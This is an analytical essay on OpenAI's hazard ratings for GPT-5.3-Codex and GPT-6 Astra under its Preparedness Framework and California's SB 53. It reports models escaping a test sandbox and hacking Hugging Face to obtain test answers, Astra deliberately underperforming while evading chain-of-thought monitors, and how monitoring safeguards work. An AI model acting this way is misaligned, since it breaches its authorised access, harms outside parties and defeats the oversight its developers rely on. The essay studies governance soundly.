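| Framework: the risk behind those duties | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass technical controls could undermine OpenAI's handling of every other risk | OpenAI |
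| Framework: appendix on misaligned models | A lack of autonomy is one of several arguments that can show the safeguards are sufficient | Midas Project |
| System card, February 2026 | Safeguards apply when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The framework mentions autonomy when it explains why a model with High cybersecurity ability might be dangerous inside the company, and it is reasonable to interpret a duty in light of its purpose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 version, gave the same interpretation of the duty as the Midas Project but qualified it with "probably".

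The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The list of duties has no condition about autonomy. It does limit the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use, so the drafters knew how to add a condition. Under the appendix, OpenAI may also argue that the risk is low enough because a model can't act autonomously, but it has to support that argument with tests of long-range autonomy. Under the system card's interpretation, the company doesn't have to show that the risk is low enough unless the model is autonomous.

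That case would have been hard to make. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a test of how well models complete command-line tasks. It monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. If the duty applied, OpenAI probably hadn't met it.

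The company also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that ability out, but for autonomy it wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that the model was capable enough. Under the cybersecurity standard, weak tests of autonomy would have been a reason to add safeguards. Mowshowitz made the same objection. The NRC's staff had shifted the burden of proof in a similar way at Davis-Besse.

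None of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's definition, the model would have to complete something as serious as a major cyberattack, tricking people where necessary. The model's failure on Irregular's harder scenarios suggests that it couldn't. On the other hand, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress over tens of hours of analysis, and the Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy.

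### A high rating with a lighter duty

The dispute is an example of redefinition, because OpenAI kept the rating but changed its account of what the rating required. In the decision model, C is the cost of declaring that a model has reached High. By February the safeguards against misuse were ready, so OpenAI had already incurred most of their cost. Those against misalignment were not ready, and waiting for them could have restricted OpenAI's own use of the model. That use was valuable, since OpenAI said its engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its release.

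Reading the duty narrowly removed that burden without any change to a test result. It also let OpenAI accurately describe its rating as precautionary. Anyone checking only for a rating that was too low would have found nothing wrong with the cybersecurity level.

The evidence that the burden of complying influenced OpenAI's interpretation is circumstantial. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear, and the timing was convenient, as it was when Anthropic changed its security standard eight days before first having to meet it. But people often discover that a rule is badly drafted when they first have to apply it, and this was the first time a model had triggered the cybersecurity duties. No internal document or testimony like Karnofsky's shows that anyone at OpenAI chose the reading to avoid a delay. OpenAI also disclosed the problem itself, in the same document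 as the rating.

Mowshowitz pointed out that the law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A company that had never promised safeguards against misalignment could have released the same model with no legal risk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought SB 53 required very little, because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, which the law would have allowed.

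OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Its good faith might protect it from a claim that it had misled the public, but SB 53 has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and any fine would depend on how serious the violation was.

### California's response and OpenAI's new framework

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that, about a week later, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a programme to build up his office's AI expertise. It also reports that the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the company's safety.

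On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The Midas Project had treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 enforces. OpenAI designates the new document as its framework under that law and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

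The new document defines a cybersecurity level, Tier 2, almost the same way as High, but does not require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a Tier 2 model. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" safeguards and covers misaligned models under a separate set of levels for loss of control, most of which it describes as exploratory. If the attorney general can enforce only this document, the promise at the centre of the February dispute may no longer be enforceable as a framework commitment. The ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk still applies to what OpenAI writes elsewhere.

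One would expect this if legal enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. But the document had to satisfy both European and Californian rules, and OpenAI may simply have wanted one text for both. Separating legal obligations from more ambitious internal goals could even encourage a company to keep those goals ambitious, though outsiders would then have less power to hold the company to them.

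The argument about autonomy resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to a hacking test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Johnston said that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as a reason for not having the safeguards. His point is strong for the July models, but their behavior doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

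SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report generally depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. According to the Assembly's analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to those that cause actual harm. The law's threshold therefore excluded an event its supporters would probably have wanted to know about.

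In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law, which it had lobbied against the year before, by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI's new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule for all developers would impose similar costs on OpenAI's competitors, and one executive suggested that it could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Midas Project's complaint concerns a different event.

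### Counting calculations instead of judging ability

Some legal duties depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, which takes much less judgement to determine than a hazard rating. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times as high.

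A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Suppose it plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,600,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations,

just over the European threshold. Reaching California's would take about ten times as many chips or ten months.

An auditor can also check the answer. Training the usual design of language model takes roughly six operations per internal number in the model for each fragment of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion such numbers, trained on 17 trillion fragments, would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer reported a much lower total, the auditor could compare it with the chip records, the electricity bills and the size of the model. In Gujarat, a second measurement of the same chimney exposed false readings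 in much the same way. A claim that a model lacks long-range autonomy is far harder to check when nobody has a good test for such autonomy.

A developer could still deliberately stay below a threshold. For example, it could stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would avoid the European presumption and probably leave the model almost as capable. If many developers did this, their reported totals would bunch below the threshold, even if every figure were accurate. Dividing the work into an original training run and later improvements wouldn't lower the total under SB 53, which counts both. But the law's definition doesn't mention the computing used to run a larger model whose answers become training material for a smaller one. It also doesn't count the extra computing a model uses when it takes longer to work out an answer, which can make it more capable without further training.

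The companies with the most capable models have less reason to do any of this, because they would have to give up the scale that keeps them ahead. The European rule also leaves room for judgment, since a developer can argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model that is under it.

The larger problem is that the number of operations doesn't measure danger. Two models can use the same amount of computing and differ greatly in their ability to hack, depending on what they learned from. And if training methods become three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer can match the capability of a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The new model would be outside California's law and only just inside Europe's. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed an earlier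 bill, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". From 2027, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

In both laws, the count of operations mainly determines which developers have to assess their models, not what they find. OpenAI couldn't easily deny that it had trained a model large enough to fall under SB 53, but it still decided what counted as High, whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, and what would follow if it had.

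### Government evaluators and approval before release

Laws that leave these decisions to companies have been easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how much power a federal evaluator should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic's plan would have let the evaluator block a release, but OpenAI's June 2026 plan would not.

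OpenAI's plan appeared around the same time as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that OpenAI's plan would also write state laws, including SB 53, into federal law. Developers nationwide would then be held to safety levels they write themselves, as they are under SB 53.

With a federal evaluator, people who don't pay for the safeguards would decide at least part of the rating. They might not be completely independent, because regulators may still hesitate to impose a large cost on a company, as the cases of Davis-Besse and the state bank examiners suggest. Government evaluators would also depend on developers for access to models, computing power and information about how each model works.

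Under SB 53, OpenAI could release GPT-5.3-Codex while outsiders argued about its framework. If the release had required approval, an unresolved question about the model's autonomy could have delayed it, giving OpenAI a reason to develop better tests. But the disputed safeguards concerned OpenAI's internal use of the model, and the Hugging Face break-in also began inside the company. A rule that applied only before public release would not have covered either, but evaluators working inside the company might have seen them.

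## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity risk rating, Critical. OpenAI assigned this rating itself, even though the rating required safeguards that slowed the company's research and limited what customers could do with the model. It did not choose the level below, which suggests that costly duties do not always push ratings down.

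A model reaches that top level, called Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown ("zero-day") flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said this threshold sounded "extremely high" when the framework's current wording appeared in April 2025, and Astra reached it within 17 months.

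### From warning to release in four weeks

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Two other OpenAI models escape from a test and break into Hugging Face |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI about the break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses internal work on the model that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
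| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra, with limits on its hacking abilities |

OpenAI made its first announcement quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator took a month to raise Fukushima to level 7, and WHO took two months to act on its staff's proposal to declare an Ebola emergency.

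OpenAI then tested Astra on real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a goal, the source code and some standard tools. They could step in for safety but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

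OpenAI rated Astra Critical, although some evidence could have supported keeping it at High and calling for more research. The security firm Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only two targets in its own expert tests.

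### What the rating cost

Some of the burden on OpenAI came from the Hugging Face break-in and would have arisen without the rating. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at Critical. But OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped the training after the break-in to make its training systems more secure.

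The burden of the rating itself is easier to see in the work on Astra. From 7 August, OpenAI required its strictest security controls for that work, and on 18 August many tasks were still waiting to meet them. It also extended automatic monitoring, previously required only for training and tests, to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. If 1,000 chips were running the model, the monitors would need the equivalent of another 200.

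Customers bore some of the burden too. OpenAI initially reserved Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When asked to write a working demonstration of a security flaw, a normal task for people who defend software, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

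OpenAI also warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including long ones that had nothing to do with security. Users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, may be able to review the problem and continue, but when a business connects its own software to Astra, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

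### What Critical required in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and a second edition in April 2025. It was still using the second edition when it rated Astra, and its announcement, *Path to Astra*, links to that edition. The company had promised in August to revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on rules for training.

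| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | OpenAI's conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits needed for Critical | In all software projects | In many hardened, critical systems | Applied the 2025 definition |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | Paused work that didn't meet new controls and continued work that did |
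| Release | Only if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Judged the safeguards sufficient and restricted some abilities |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed a company team to keep developing a Critical model once it had good enough safeguards. The instruction to "halt further development" comes from the 2025 edition, which was in force when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its high rating. The texts therefore do not support the explanation that OpenAI gave the rating because it had made the duty less burdensome by replacing a halt with safeguards.

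The 2025 edition also made Critical easier to reach, since no model is likely to break into all software. A company trying to avoid the level would be expected to make it harder to reach. But the edition also made the condition for release vaguer. The 2023 condition relied on Medium, a defined level, whereas under the 2025 condition OpenAI decides for itself when it has sufficiently minimised a risk.

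OpenAI could still meet the duty in practice because the halt in the 2025 edition lasts only until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard of protection is, and OpenAI writes that standard. Karnofsky had feared that Anthropic's old policy would mean a pause of several years, but OpenAI set requirements that it could meet in less than four weeks. Nothing shows that OpenAI would have rated Astra lower if the requirements had taken a year to meet, but the case can't show that a company would still give a Critical rating if the duty were that burdensome.

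It is also doubtful that OpenAI fully carried out the halt. On 7 August it listed new security controls but didn't say whether they amounted to the missing Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development of Astra, which is milder than the framework's wording. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating on 1 September, when the safeguards were ready. On that reading, a company can avoid the halt by not confirming a rating until it has met the requirements.

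The 2023 edition was stricter about timing, requiring safeguards by the time a model reached Critical. In its worked example, a model is forecast to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until the safeguards are in place, and an outside auditor checks them before development continues. With Astra, OpenAI was still moving work to more secure systems after its tests suggested that the model might be Critical. The 2025 edition also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI did not update it.

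As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was cautious about the rating and more lenient about the duties that followed from it. It had interpreted a duty narrowly in February, and in August it treated a duty to halt as a duty to pause whatever didn't yet meet the new controls. The August interpretation is easier to defend, because a halt is meant to prevent unsafe development and OpenAI did stop some important work.

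The framework OpenAI designates under California's SB 53 is less demanding than its Preparedness Framework. It repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, as Tier 3 for cyber offence. Its safeguards section rules out releasing a model while the remaining risk is too high, but doesn't include the instruction to halt development. OpenAI therefore took less legal risk by giving the rating than the Preparedness Framework alone would suggest.

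### The judgement about the safeguards

Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, it could release the model only if the safeguards were good enough, and finding that they weren't would have been expensive. OpenAI judged the safeguards itself, on the same day it gave the rating and two days before the release.

OpenAI had some good evidence. When attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gives a model very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

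Other results were less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading this reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't have time to finish testing whether Astra could do so during long tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere.

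This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra. The poor monitoring results came from tests that instructed the model to hide, and OpenAI disclosed them prominently in its *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI had a stronger incentive to judge favourably here than when it set the rating, and outsiders had less to check because OpenAI kept its full safeguards report private.

The assessment's independence is also unclear. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. The 2023 edition made that team responsible for testing models and forecasting their risks.

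### Other reasons for a high rating

The Hugging Face break-in probably made a high rating less burdensome and more attractive. OpenAI was already isolating its training systems and expanding its monitoring, so it would have done some of the work required by a Critical rating for Astra anyway. In the decision model, this lowers C. The break-in also raised L, because a second one involving a model that OpenAI had rated too low would have been much harder to explain. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but agreed that the incident had made them more urgent.

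The letter of 3 August raised L further. In it, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to check that its test environment was isolated, and of not noticing the escape until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records, including any internal concerns or recommendations about safeguards for testing. If OpenAI's testers had thought Astra was Critical and its managers had announced High, those records could have ended up in court.

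The letter is a poor explanation for the first announcement, despite arriving only four days before it, because it doesn't mention capability ratings and can't account for the test results. It also demanded that OpenAI stop internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking. OpenAI's later tests on the browser and the operating system appear to be of that kind, and without them the company would have had much weaker grounds for the rating. A ban on dangerous tests can therefore make a dangerous model harder to identify.

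The legal risk under SB 53 probably had less influence, because the law's fines are tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Lawsuits over actual damage could cost far more.

The prospect of outside testing may also have mattered. On 7 August OpenAI promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra's abilities. A company has less to gain from reporting a low figure if it expects others to repeat its measurements. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were in a similar position once engineers began rechecking their work. But the only outside results in the system card's section on hacking ability are from Irregular, and they did not rule out a lower rating. The card's results from the UK AI Security Institute concern monitoring.

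Sincere caution is also a plausible explanation, and evidence for it predates the break-in. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out, and in May it described this as its practice in the document it wrote for SB 53. The first announcement about Astra followed the same rule. By August, caution and self-interest were both reasons for the same rating, so we can't tell from the rating alone which was decisive.

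### When a high rating is worth something

The decision model assumed that declaring a hazard only costs the rater money. If a high rating also brings the rater a benefit b, the rater will declare when

p > (C − b)/L.

Suppose that C is 40 and L is 50, as in one row of the earlier example. If the rater gains no benefit from declaring a hazard, it declares one only when the probability of the hazard is above 80%. A benefit of 30 lowers this threshold to 20%, and with a benefit of more than 40 the rater would declare a hazard even if it knew there was none. Vaccine manufacturers had an interest of this kind in 2009, when their contracts depended on WHO declaring a pandemic, although they weren't the raters.

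For an AI company, the most obvious benefit is publicity. Saying that a model can break into well-protected systems also implies that it is very good at programming. Two months after Astra's rating, OpenAI announced a product called GPT-6 Cyber, which is listed on its *Safety* news page, and the rating must have helped to sell it.

The publicity can also be unwelcome. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported doubts about taking the industry's warnings at face value, but also that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone his down. Those investors evidently didn't see the warnings as good advertising. Rivals can also exploit a high rating. After OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety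 standoff* (2026). Lawmakers were already preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, Rep. Lieu's office noted that month in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

A danger rating can also justify restricting access to a model. A company might want to do this for commercial reasons, for example because it is short of computing power or wants to favour large customers. The clearest case to examine is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Anthropic said these organisations would use the model to secure their software.

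Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If the restriction had been meant mainly to keep the ability scarce, it would probably have lasted longer. The launch doesn't show that the warning was accurate, and even an accurate warning can be good advertising.

The remaining benefit of a high rating is that it can lead to rules that burden rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to impose security requirements on AI developers and on the services that run their models. OpenAI has already paid for much of this protection, so a general rule would raise its competitors' costs more than its own. But the proposal draws on the Hugging Face break-in, which would have supported the same argument even if OpenAI had rated Astra High instead of Critical.

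Several details of Astra's rating suggest that OpenAI was not exaggerating the model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one task, the model had failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, although the model had solved 78% of a set of real debugging problems that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. A High rating there would have been impressive and would have required only security controls that Astra already needed.

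The duties attached to Critical also make exaggeration less likely, because the rating required OpenAI to monitor Astra constantly, hold back some of its training and withhold its most marketable hacking abilities from most customers. Without such duties, companies would find it easier to rate their models honestly, as Karnofsky argued, but they could also exaggerate the danger without giving anything up.
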